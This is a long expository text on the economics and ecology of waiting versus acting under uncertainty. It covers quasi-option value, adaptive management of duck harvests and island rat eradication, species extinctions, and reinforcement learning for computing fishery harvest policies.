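In a hypothetical example, draining a wetland yields 10 in each of two periods. Keeping it yields 8 in the first period. In the second, it yields 30 if the wetland turns out to matter a great deal, which has a probability of 0.3, and 2 otherwise.

| Choice | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep for good | 8 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4 | 18.4 |
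| Wait, learn, then choose | 8 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 | 24 |

Waiting is better than either draining the wetland now or keeping it permanently, but a planner who compares only those two options will drain it. Waiting is worth 24 and keeping the wetland permanently is worth 18.4, so the quasi-option value is 24 − 18.4 = 5.6. All of it comes from the cases where the wetland turns out to be worth little, because the planner can then drain it and get 10 instead of 2.

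Definitions of quasi-option value differ, so readers should check which one the analyst used. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the value of the better immediate choice from the value of waiting. Here that gives 24 − 20 = 4, which is the net gain from waiting. Under Fisher and Hanemann's definition, the planner still has to subtract 1.6, the amount by which draining the wetland is worth more than keeping it, to get the net gain.

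The calculation assumes that the information arrives before the second decision. If it arrives in time only with probability $q$, waiting is worth

$$18.4 + 5.6q,$$

which beats draining only when $q$ exceeds about 0.29. Suppose ecologists need somewhere between four and fifteen years to find out how much the wetland matters, and the planner must decide again in five. If they have a one-in-four chance of finishing by then, waiting is worth 19.8 and the planner should drain now. Slow feedback thus weakens the case for waiting, even though the harm from draining is just as permanent.

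The information also has to be accurate enough to justify waiting. If a survey always arrives in time but gives the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 21.7. Below about 66% accuracy, draining now is better. An AI forecast that arrives quickly can be more useful than a slow field study, but only if someone has checked how often such forecasts are right.

Quasi-option value can be small compared with other parts of the decision. Using partly invented figures, Fisher and Hanemann estimated it for a Mexican mountainside where a wild perennial relative of corn grows. They put the expected later benefits at about $3.1 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value came to $0.33 billion, so developing at once made sense only if it earned at least that much more than preservation in the first period. The OECD also describes a 2002 study of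 Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Where the argument breaks down

Delay gains nothing if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, or if the planner will no longer be free to act on the information when it arrives. In the wetland example, such a delay loses 1.6.

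The argument also assumes that learning doesn't depend on what the planner does. If the only way to discover the wetland's value is to drain part of it and see whether floods get worse downstream, the planner learns nothing by leaving it alone. Draining a tenth of it as a trial would be worth 23.6, if the benefits scale with area and the trial reveals the value of the rest.

This kind of learning can reverse the irreversibility effect. If draining yielded 9 per period instead of 10, a planner with no way to learn would keep the whole wetland, since keeping it would be worth 18.4 and draining it 18. The trial would be worth about 22.8, so the chance to learn would justify draining land the planner would otherwise keep. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) accept that learning by acting can strengthen the case for either acting or waiting,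 and that it is hard to tell which without studying the particular case.

Keeping a choice open may also require spending money that nobody can recover. If the planner had to spend 5 on repairing a sluice to keep the wetland wet, waiting would be worth 19, and draining now would be better. Climate policy has the same problem, because a power company can't recover the money it spent on a plant it turns out not to need, and carbon dioxide is hard to remove from the air once emitted. Charles Kolstad studied these two kinds of irreversibility together in 1996. The first is a reason to delay pollution control and the second is a reason to act early, so the prospect of learning more may favour either more control now or less.

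In 1997 Alistair and David Ulph showed that expecting to learn more about global warming can justify higher emissions today. Being unable to take emissions back matters only if people would later want to take them back. If even the worst news would only make people cut emissions sharply, they can wait for the news before cutting.

Larry Epstein had published a general test in 1980. Let $x$ be the share of the wetland drained now, and let $J$ be the best later result the planner can expect, given $x$ and the probabilities they hold after learning. Roughly, better information never favours a larger $x$ if the slope $\partial J/\partial x$ is a concave function of those probabilities, meaning that its value at an average of two beliefs is at least the average of its values at each. In the wetland example, the slope is

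$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = 10 - \max(10, E[K]),$$

which passes. The Ulphs' climate model does not. Failing the test settles nothing, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2007), in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, worked on conditions that are both.

*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) gives a more intuitive version, based on how the value of information changes with the first decision. In the wetland example, information is worth 5.6 if the planner drains nothing and zero if they drain everything. When its value falls steadily like this as more is drained, the prospect of learning favours draining less. An adviser who can't say how the value changes shouldn't cite the irreversibility effect as a reason to wait.

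### When waiting is the irreversible choice

In conservation, unlike in the wetland example, waiting is often permanent and acting is not. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper considers a lake that a government can protect by building a treatment plant. They call a period "critical" if, without action during that period, later action could never be worthwhile, whatever anyone learned. If the government does nothing in a critical period, later information has no value because the government cannot use it. A government that builds the plant can still shut it down if the lake turns out to matter less than people thought. The prospect of learning therefore strengthens the case for acting now.

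The result is less clear if the damage becomes permanent only after a delay, or if the lake eventually recovers. Information then has some value whether or not the government acts, and it may be worth more in either case. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that it is usually worth more if the government acts, but they call this an empirical question.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a small climate model in which the gain from waiting grows with how much new information narrows the uncertainty, while a penalty for irreversible emissions counts against waiting. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of early tipping points favour acting soon. According to the text, studies with realistic climate figures usually find that irreversibility outweighs the gain from waiting,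 which supports a carbon tax in the near term.

Waiting had irreversible consequences for the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common until the mid-1980s, but surveys in 1994 and 1998 found a marked decline. The government listed it as endangered in 2001, and a 2004 recovery plan included intensive monitoring and research into the cause of the decline. By 2005, the bat's numbers had fallen more than 80% from their 1994 level.

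*Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) describes what happened next. In 2006 the government's scientific committee advised that radical action might be necessary, possibly including captive breeding. Scientists monitoring the bats urged the minister to catch some immediately as insurance. In January 2009 perhaps 20 bats remained, and researchers warned that the species would be extinct by June unless the survivors were caught. The minister instead recommended a trial of keeping a similar species in captivity, although people had known how to keep such bats for 40 years. The minister also set up an expert group. On 28 June the group recommended capturing the bats, and the government agreed on 1 July.

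Eight scientists and a group of volunteers then spent four weeks on the island without catching a bat, according to Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails*. Detectors recorded the last call on 26 August.

The trial on another species might have taught something, but it had almost no chance of finishing in time, so $q$ from the wetland example was close to zero. The longer search for a cause was easier to justify, because a captive colony would not have made the wild safe for the bats to return to. But researchers never established the cause, and they could have kept looking with some of the bats in cages. Catching bats would have put those bats at risk, but it would have kept more choices open than leaving them all in the wild.

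It is less certain that faster action would have saved the species. Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, date the appeal for captive breeding to 2008 and its formal version to January 2009. They write that the appeal may already have come too late. The delay was about three years by Martin and colleagues' account, but only about six months if counted from the formal appeal. Woinarski and colleagues also fault the researchers who wrote the 2004 plan for not considering captive breeding, and the monitoring programme for having no thresholds that would trigger a rescue.

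Martin and colleagues contrast the bat with the orange-bellied parrot. In March 2010 an analysis showed that the parrot would probably die out in the wild within three to five years. Its recovery team began emergency action within a day, drafted a plan within three weeks, and brought 21 more young birds into captivity in the next breeding season. But the team had started a captive population in 1986 and already had about 170 birds, so it needed to expand a colony rather than start one with the last survivors. The parrot was also colourful and better known than the bat. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a few cases can't separate the effect of leadership from that of a species' public appeal. They also accept that it might have been right to spend the money on other species instead of the bat, but nobody openly made that choice.

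Christmas Island itself provides somewhat better evidence. After losing the bat and a native skink, the environment department bred two other local lizards in captivity. Both later disappeared from the wild, but by 2017 the captive colonies were doing well. If the department had waited to identify the cause of the decline, it would probably have lost those species too.

### The precautionary principle as a decision rule

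The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under stricter versions, anyone who proposes an action must first show that it is safe.

The two versions of the precautionary principle lead to the same decision about cane toads but can lead to different decisions about a rescue. A strict rule would have left the last pipistrelles in the wild, because nobody could have shown that catching them was safe. The Rio wording supports catching them if capture counts as cost-effective. A strict rule also favours whatever managers are already doing, even if that is the riskier course.

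The Rio wording is incomplete as an instruction to a computer. It rules out one excuse for delay, but someone still has to decide how likely the damage must be before the rule applies and how much can be spent on protection. Quasi-option value gives a more exact reason for caution, but calculating it requires probabilities that people may not trust. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich tried to connect the two ideas. They found that the prospect of learning can justify caution even without irreversibility, depending on how people value later gains and losses. An instruction to "take precautions" therefore can't replace a comparison of the harm from acting with the harm from waiting.

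### How long to keep learning

Managers often need a date by which to stop studying and act. *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters* (Martin, Camaclang and colleagues, 2017) calculates one for northern abalone, a threatened sea snail in Canada. Habitat protection must begin by that date, despite remaining uncertainty, to keep the risk of extinction acceptable. In a later model, which Camaclang and colleagues tested on abalone and koalas, the recommended time for research is shorter when habitat is disappearing quickly (The Wildlife Society, *When learning ends and action begins*).

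Waiting can also help when it brings no new information. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* examines forest birds in South Australia and Paraguay. Past clearing will slowly drive some of these species extinct unless forest is restored. In the model, managers who delayed much of their spending achieved more, and sooner, than managers who spent everything at the start. Delaying works when money or skill grows faster than species disappear and nobody takes the unspent money away.

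Bach, Minderman and colleagues (2022), in *Intervene or wait?*, tested rules for waiting in a simulation. Forty farmers cull animals that eat their crops, while a manager tries to keep the population near a target by making culling more or less costly. The researchers compared three rules over 20 time steps, with 100 runs for each setting:

- **Always adjust.** The manager revises the culling rules at every step. The animals died out in 15% of runs.
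- **Wait if the latest count is near the target.** The animals died out in more than 90% of runs once "near" meant more than 20% either side of the target.
- **Wait only if the next count should be near the target too.** The manager extends the line through the last two counts. This did at least as well as constant adjustment, even when "near" meant up to 80% either side, and the manager could skip up to 40% of the adjustments.

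The rule based on the latest count failed because a falling population passes through the safe range on its way down. The manager had relaxed the limits when there were too many animals, then kept them relaxed when the count was in the safe range. A simple forecast avoided most of these mistakes.

The forecast was even more useful when the manager had less money and could save some by waiting. With a budget 20% smaller, the population went extinct in 76% of runs under constant adjustment. Using the forecast to decide when to wait reduced this to 7% if each wait added 30% to the budget, but only to 71% if waiting saved nothing. But the simulated manager always knew the exact number of animals. Bach and colleagues expect counting errors to hurt the forecasting rule more than constant adjustment, so these results don't transfer directly to a stock like northern cod.

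### How long to fund a new technology

Funding research is another way to wait, and it needs a stopping date too. A reef manager might fund research on heat-tolerant corals for later use while the reef declines and other projects go without money. In a hypothetical case, the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the technology can work and that, if it can, each year of research has a 10% chance of success. After ten years without success, the manager's estimate that it can work should fall to about 26%, and after twenty years to about 11%. At some point the money would do more good elsewhere.

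In *Developing new technologies to protect ecosystems*, Pascal, Chadès and colleagues (2025) use an AI planning method to calculate such a limit. The method accounts for the possibility that a finished technology will work less well than expected once managers deploy it. According to QUT (2025), the best development time for the Great Barrier Reef ranged from 0 to 45 years, depending on how confident managers were that the technology would be effective. In some cases the best choice was not to invest at all. Because the result depends so heavily on managers' confidence, a poor estimate of it makes the calculation less useful, and a technology's developers have an incentive to make that estimate high.

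*Planning research and development in poor data and urgent decision-making contexts* (Pascal, Adams and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, measured the benefit of learning in the model. Reducing uncertainty improved biodiversity outcomes by 20% on average, and plans that adjusted to new evidence did better than plans that didn't in 70% of the scenarios.

Funding decisions can also be hard to reverse. *Interventions to help coral reefs under global change* warns that poor choices can tie up money in inferior methods and prevent better ones from being developed. Cheap, easy options can do this too, even though they look safe.

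### What an adviser should state

A recommendation to wait, whether from a scientist, an optimisation program or a language model, should include what will be lost by waiting, what people will learn from it, and by when. "Continue monitoring" includes none of these. Managers had excellent monitoring of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, but the species still went extinct.

An adviser who wanted to delay the latest northern cod quota increase by a year would estimate the immediate loss at 21,000 tonnes of landings, some of which boats might catch later. The adviser would also have to say who is investigating the missing tags, when they will report, and which results would change the quota. Waiting to see how this year's catch affects breeding is a different proposal, because that delay would last until at least 2031.

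If a computer model already represents the decision, a programmer can estimate the value of waiting by solving the model with and without the future surveys and comparing the results. The programmer should then delay the surveys by a few years in the model and see whether the advice changes. The adviser should also name the action that managers will take if the deadline passes without an answer. Martin and colleagues want recovery plans to include triggers of this kind and to make institutions accountable for acting on them.

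## Learning while acting: how adaptive management works and why it often fails

Managers who decide to act now can still choose and monitor the action so that it improves the next decision. The ecologist C. S. Holling described how to do this in a 1978 book, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed the mathematics in another in 1986. Their method, adaptive management, is a cycle:

1. The people affected agree on objectives, and managers list the possible actions, including doing nothing.
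2. Scientists write down rival models of how the system works.
3. They record what each model predicts for each action before anyone acts.
4. Managers choose an action and carry it out.
5. Field staff monitor the result.
6. Scientists give more weight to the models that predicted the result better, and managers use the new weights to choose the next action.

Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, observe that many people believe they already practice adaptive management because they monitor something. But if nobody recorded a prediction beforehand, almost any result can seem to confirm what managers already thought.

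### How evidence shifts the weights

In a hypothetical example, a dam operator releases a flood each spring to help fish spawn. One model predicts a good spawning year with probability 0.6 and its rival with probability 0.4. The operator starts with equal weight on both. After each year, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of model $i$:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the old weight and $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gave to what happened. After one good year, the first model's weight rises from 50% to 60%. If the next year is bad, it falls back to 50%.

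Johnson and Pine recommend this kind of updating because it carries evidence from one cycle to the next. Managers can learn a lot about floods by combining evidence from many spawning seasons, even though each season provides little.

### How long learning takes

Each good year multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each bad year divides them by 1.5. If that model is right, six years in ten are good, so the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of $(0.6 - 0.4)\ln 1.5 \approx 0.081$ a year. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, therefore takes about

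$$\frac{\ln 20}{(0.6-0.4)\ln 1.5} \approx 37 \text{ observations.}$$

The exact average is 40 years, because the odds move in whole steps and overshoot the target. By chance, about one operator in eleven would still be waiting after 80 years, and about 4% would at some point reach 20-to-1 odds in favor of the wrong model.

Ten similar dams on independent rivers would supply ten observations a year and shorten the wait to about four years. If the effect on fish takes eight years to show, the wait grows by eight years, as long as the operators keep releasing floods in the meantime. If they instead wait for each result before releasing another flood, the delay repeats each time.

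| | No delay | Eight-year delay, acting every year | Eight-year delay, waiting for each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One river | 37 years | 45 years | About 300 years |
| Ten independent rivers | 4 years | 12 years | About 30 years |

Rivers in one region share droughts and heatwaves, so their results are rarely independent. If the correlation between those results is 0.3, ten rivers provide roughly as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and learning takes about 14 years even without a delay.

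The time needed also depends on how much the models' predictions differ. If one model gave a good year a probability of 0.8 and the other gave it 0.2, data from one river would settle the question in four or five years. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it would take about 150 years.

### Choosing an action for what it will reveal

In passive adaptive management, managers choose the action that looks best under the current weights and learn what they can from the result. In active adaptive management, they choose an action partly for what they expect to learn from it. Some writers define the terms differently, for example by calling any approach with a single model passive.

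A passive manager can get stuck with the worse option. Suppose the dam operator could also keep the river steady, which gives a good year with probability 0.55 under both models. If the operator weights the models equally, a flood gives a good year with probability 0.5. The operator therefore keeps the river steady, learns nothing about floods, and makes the same choice every year, even if the first model is right and floods are better.

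An active operator would release floods for a while to find out whether they are better. With one river, this loses an average of 0.05 good years annually, or nearly two good years over the 37-year experiment. Floods have a 50% chance of turning out to be better, so the average gain afterwards is 0.025 good years annually, and making up the loss takes another 74 years. With ten independent rivers, the total loss is the same, but the experiment lasts about four years and making up the loss takes another seven.

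So active learning is a good investment only in some places. Walters (1997) notes in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* that experiments seldom look worthwhile to economists who discount future benefits by 3% a year or more. Fish and other vertebrates usually take a decade or two to respond fully, so most of the benefit goes to the next generation of managers.

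### Duck hunting: learning for thirty years

The best-documented success of adaptive management is the programme that has guided American duck-hunting rules since 1995. Its scientists disagreed about how much hunting adds to the deaths that would have happened anyway, and about how much breeding declines when ducks are crowded. They combined two answers to each question into four models of the mallard population. Each year officials choose restrictive, moderate or liberal rules, or close the season. Crews count breeding ducks from the air and on the ground, other staff band ducks to estimate survival, and surveys of hunters show how many they shot.

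*Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, 2011) reports that evidence shifted the model weights, which led to more conservative harvesting than in the programme's early years. The programme is passive, meaning that officials did not set the rules to speed up learning. *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests* (Johnson and Kendall, 2002) estimated that this passive approach would work nearly as well as the best active one, given the models, objectives and rules available.

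The objective was a bigger problem. The programme set out to maximise the number of ducks hunters could shoot over the long term, with an adjustment when the population fell below its target. Johnson and Pine write that managers came to see this as a poor substitute for what hunters valued, which was taking part in the hunt and enjoying it. Updating the weights could not have revealed the mistake, because the weights only measure how well each model predicts duck numbers. After 20 years of the programme, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues concluded in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (2015) that managers also need to study how society values waterfowl and how those values change.

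Climate change adds another difficulty, because learning from old data works only if the ducks still respond to hunting and water as they did when crews collected the data. A manager who doubts that they do can give old evidence less weight, but then less evidence accumulates. In the one-river example, discounting past evidence by 5% a year makes the average log-odds level off at a value equivalent to odds of about 5 to 1. After a run of good years, the odds would still exceed 20 to 1, which would happen in about one year in seven, but they would not stay there however long the operator kept monitoring.

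Williams and Brown suggest several ways to cope, such as modelling the environmental trend or assigning weights to rival scenarios of change. Runge and Ashander (2023) developed methods for computing harvest policies that change over time, and applied them to mallards under several projected futures for their breeding habitat on the Canadian prairies. Scientists have also begun to reconsider the programme as a whole. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) has a session on reconsidering duck harvest management in North America, which includes Scott Boomer and Fred Johnson's "An emerging crisis for AHM" (adaptive harvest management).

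Another weakness is that Bayesian updating only compares the models on the list, so if all four are poor, the least bad one still gains weight. A forecast that repeats the last count has predicted near-term duck numbers more reliably than the programme's mechanistic models. Scientists should include a simple benchmark like this so that they notice when the whole set needs replacing.

The observations are also old by the time hunters go out. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) is meant to inform the rules for the 2027–28 season, which opens after the spring 2027 count comes in. *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States* (Johnson, Fackler and colleagues, 2016) adapts the Markov decision process to cases like this, where managers must decide just before a new observation arrives.

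The 2026 mallard estimate is the lowest in 33 years, although the total for all breeding ducks was 33.4 million, close to the 33.9 million in 2025 (Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026)). Scientists cited by Ducks Unlimited mainly blame drought and lost wetlands, so the low estimate does not show that the programme failed. The programme has succeeded in using evidence to change decisions for three decades. But it covers the whole country, so nobody can compare the ducks with a population under ordinary management to find out how many more ducks the programme has produced.

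### Rats: learning within weeks

In 2017 a Brazilian team set out to remove black rats from Ilha do Meio, an uninhabited 18-hectare island with breeding seabirds and a skink found only in its archipelago. The team proposed four methods, but regulatory, financial and practical limits ruled out three of them, including dropping poison from the air. The only remaining option was bait stations that staff filled by hand (Micheletti, Mello and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population*).

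The plan assumed 49 rats per hectare and called for 72 stations, 50 metres apart, with 9 kilograms of bait. The first trapping session, in August, gave an estimate of 540 rats per hectare. The rats also ranged over shorter distances than expected, so many might never have reached a station. The team immediately switched to 315 stations 20 metres apart and put out about ten times as much bait.

Then the bait blocks went mouldy and land crabs competed for them, so the team tried pellets in upturned bottles. By October the estimated density had fallen to 3.5 rats per hectare, and in January 2018 the traps caught none. Cameras found no rats in 2023 either. The work cost about US$60,000. Masked boobies and the skinks then increased faster than on a neighbouring island that still had rats, but other causes are possible because there was only one comparison island.

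The team learned quickly because its first assumption was wrong by a factor of eleven, an error large enough to detect in a single trapping session. Bait also kills rats within days, so the team could see the effect of each change before the next visit. This was a limited form of adaptive management, since the team corrected one plan and did not test rival treatments side by side. But it shows that a small team with little money can manage adaptively when feedback is quick and everyone agrees on the goal.

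### How often agencies actually do it

Projects like these are rare. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in ecology and related fields. Only 61 claimed to describe adaptive management in practice, and these covered 54 projects. Of those projects, 27 reported quantitative results, and 13 compared the results with an explicit model. Few of the 13 lasted longer than a decade.

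Micheletti and colleagues cite another review with a similar result. More than half of its 187 papers recommended adaptive management, but fewer than 5% reported using it successfully, and none measured its benefits or costs.

Walters's own record is just as discouraging. Over 20 years, Walters helped plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts 25 times. Seven of these efforts led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Most of the others produced no result or never got past modelling. Ten years later, in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters counted more than 100 attempts, most of which never led to an experiment.

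Reviews of published papers probably miss some working programmes. Kruger National Park in South Africa has used a form of adaptive management for more than 25 years, but Westgate and colleagues did not include it in their review, according to Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025) in *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*. Scientists and managers there agree in advance on upper and lower limits for indicators such as river conditions, and they act or study further when an indicator crosses a limit. The approach later spread to South Africa's other national parks and to Australia. Roux and colleagues have worked on these programmes. Their account shows that the approach can last, but it does not compare the results with those of other methods.

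Almost no one has compared the results of agencies that complete the adaptive management cycle with those of ordinary managers. Reviews show that agencies seldom complete the cycle, but they can't show that the agencies completing it get worse results.

### Weak technique or reluctant institutions

One explanation for why adaptive management often fails is that the science is too hard. Ecological models often multiply several survival rates together, so small errors compound. If a model overestimates survival by 20% at each of four life stages, it predicts about twice as many adult fish as there will be. Adding detail to the model may not help, because each addition needs data that scientists often don't have.

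Causes also tend to overlap in historical records. Lake trout in the Great Lakes collapsed when sea lampreys invaded and fishing increased at about the same time. Models based on either cause can fit the history equally well but imply very different actions. Walters argues that only an experiment can separate such causes, and warns against trying to replace experiments with more detailed models.

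The other explanation is that institutions punish managers for admitting uncertainty. In a 2007 paper, Walters attributes most failures to three problems: too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who won't admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to lead a difficult programme. Johnson and Pine argue that officials often have rational reasons to avoid adaptive management, because a public prediction exposes them to blame if it turns out wrong. Agencies then promote cautious people, who are even less likely to take the risk.

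One example is the Missouri River Recovery Program. After decades of lawsuits and legislative fights, Congress authorised a committee of federal, state, tribal and private groups to advise on the river's recovery. An independent scientific review built enough trust to move the adaptive-management recommendations forward. But some members worked outside the committee to limit what the programme could do. Better models would not have stopped them, because they were trying to rule out certain actions whatever the evidence showed.

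*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the adaptive-management process, 14% concerned laws and governing institutions, and 13% concerned the ecosystem. The "process" category includes funding, leadership and agency culture, which Walters and Johnson and Pine would call institutional, so by their definition the institutional share would be above 14%. The percentages also measure how often papers mention an obstacle, which may differ from how much damage it does.

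Governance obstacles can stop adaptive management from working even when they are uncommon. The barnacle goose was once threatened in Europe and is now the continent's most abundant goose. Its legal protection still prevents managers from setting a goal to reduce its numbers, so they can't act on what they learn.

The institutional explanation fits the history better overall. If weak models were the main obstacle, better models should have led to more experiments. In seven of Walters's cases, agencies responded to the first model by paying for more data and more elaborate models, but still had not run an experiment. But Johnson and Pine rely mostly on their own experience, and some of the reluctance they describe is reasonable. For example, to settle a long debate about Pacific halibut, managers would have had to allow heavy fishing to continue while the stock declined.

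In other cases, cost was a weaker excuse for not experimenting. Power companies on the Hudson River could have coordinated their refueling shutdowns to test whether their plants were harming fish, which would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost up to $1 billion, so even a 10% chance of having to build them meant an expected cost of up to $100 million.

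### Which obstacles AI could remove

AI can probably help most with monitoring. Walters hoped in 1997 that video, automatic sensors and satellites would make experiments affordable, and software that identifies bats from recordings now does this kind of work. Cheaper monitoring lets agencies watch more sites, and in the dam example, monitoring ten rivers instead of one saves 33 years. But adding rivers can't shorten the wait below the delay itself, so with an eight-year delay, even a hundred independent rivers would need more than eight years. Northern cod is a single stock, so better sensors can't give agencies more stocks to compare.

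Micheletti and colleagues point out that adaptive management needs statistical expertise that land managers often lack, especially in poorly funded tropical regions. An AI system could help them build rival models, compute a policy and find the action whose predicted results differ most between models. It could also keep the record that Johnson and Pine want from every programme, covering its predictions, actions, results and reasons for changing course, so that the knowledge survives when staff leave. But if an agency uses reinforcement learning instead of explicit rival models, it may become harder to tell which hypothesis a result supports.

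Better analysis can sometimes rule out an explanation without an experiment. On the Kootenai River, which flows through Montana, Idaho and British Columbia, white sturgeon stopped producing enough young after a dam was built. Walters and a colleague modelled the possible causes. Loss of backwater habitat would have caused the failure many years earlier, and loss of nutrients several years later. Reduced summer flows fitted the timing. An AI system could run many more checks like this, but it couldn't separate the effects of lampreys and fishing on lake trout if the records contained no period when one changed without the other.

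AI could also make the institutional problem worse. When scientists proposed an experiment on the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef, environmental groups opposed it, partly because they thought computer models could answer the question. A more impressive simulator would make that argument more persuasive, even if it was trained on the same ambiguous records. Johnson and Pine say that officials under pressure tend to look for a single, confident forecast. The simulator would give them one, and they could blame the simulator when the forecast failed.

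An agency can reduce this risk by requiring an AI adviser to show rival forecasts and list the results that would change its recommendation. The dam operator still has to agree to change the flow when those results arrive. Johnson and Pine want agencies to reward managers who change course because of evidence. Without such rewards, an operator who follows the system's advice and admits that last year's flood was a mistake may be worse off than one who never checked its effects.

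## Computing a policy in a simulator

A simulator can produce millions of years of fishing results in an afternoon, without risk to a real fish stock. Policies computed this way can be good, but their quality depends on how much weight the programmer gave the future and whether the simulator includes the dangers of the real fishery.

### A harvest problem in full

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a fishery simple enough to write out as a complete Markov decision process:

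- The state $s_t$ is the weight of fish in the water in year $t$.
- The action $h_t$ is that year's catch.
- The transition is $s_{t+1} = s_t + r s_t(1 - s_t/K) - h_t + \varepsilon_t$. Here $K = 10$ is the largest stock the water can support, $r = 0.4$ is the growth rate of a small stock, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation.
- The reward, in the simplest version, is the catch.

The stock grows fastest at half its maximum size, where it adds 1 unit a year, so boats could take 1 unit a year indefinitely. The planner wants the policy with the largest expected total

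$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t h_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward next year counts compared with the same reward this year. Let $V(s)$ be the best total anyone can expect when starting from stock $s$, and let $s'$ be next year's stock. Then

$$V(s) = \max_h \{\, h + \gamma\, E[V(s')] \,\}.$$

The best catch balances the fish landed now against the value of the fish left behind. A computer can find it by dynamic programming, which starts with a guess for $V$, applies this equation to every stock size, and repeats until the numbers settle. In 1979 William Reed proved that the best policy for stocks like this one is to fish the stock down to a target size and stop fishing whenever it is below the target.

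### What discounting does to slow harm

The discount factor alone can decide whether a slow harm affects the policy.

| Yearly discount factor | Weight of a loss 50 years away | Target stock in the example fishery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 3.6 |

The last column comes from solving $1 + r(1 - 2s/K) = 1/\gamma$, which ignores random variation. A planner who discounts more heavily leaves fewer fish to breed, because the benefit of breeding comes later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a catch worth 1 today outweighs a loss of 100 in fifty years.

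The effect is worse for species that breed slowly. If a stock can grow by at most 10% a year, a tonne of fish left in the water becomes at most 1.1 tonnes next year, which this planner values at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 tonnes today. The planner's best policy is therefore to catch every fish as fast as possible. Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that maximising profit can justify exterminating a species in this way.

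The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. Even with a factor of 0.99, if the simulator runs in months, a loss 50 years away is 600 steps away and keeps only 0.2% of its weight. Programmers may also choose the factor for technical reasons. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) explains that discounting helps the program find solutions that produce rewards within about $1/\ln(1/\gamma)$ steps, which is roughly 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and fewer than ten at 0.9. A factor chosen to make training easier can therefore determine how much a collapse 50 years away counts, without anyone having discussed it.

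A high discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, doesn't guarantee safety either. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, compared three aims in a simplified model of a system with a tipping point: maximising welfare, being sustainable, and staying within safe limits. Meeting one aim did not guarantee meeting the others. A planner who wants to rule out a collapse has to include a limit or penalty for it in the optimisation problem.

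### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

Dynamic programming has to work out an answer for every state, which soon becomes impossible. A model that tracks 20 age groups of fish, at only ten levels each, has $10^{20}$ states. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead adjusts a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers that turns a survey result into a quota. A common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), works roughly like this:

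1. The network starts with random numbers, so its first quotas are arbitrary.
2. The program runs the simulator for many years, varying the quotas a little at random.
3. For each year, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and compares the total with what a second network, the "critic", predicted.
4. It adjusts the first network so that quotas with better-than-predicted results become more likely, but limits how far each adjustment can go.
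5. It repeats this until the results stop improving.

Long delays make the third step harder. If a quota causes damage 20 years later, the total also reflects 20 other quotas and 20 years of weather, so the program needs many more runs to isolate the effect of one quota.

Early tests used problems with known answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues trained a policy on a simple fishery model and got total catches indistinguishable from the mathematical best. They also compared the policy's quotas with past catches of Argentine hake, a stock that declined between 1986 and 2014. The policy would have set lower catches every year and eventually closed the fishery, but nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

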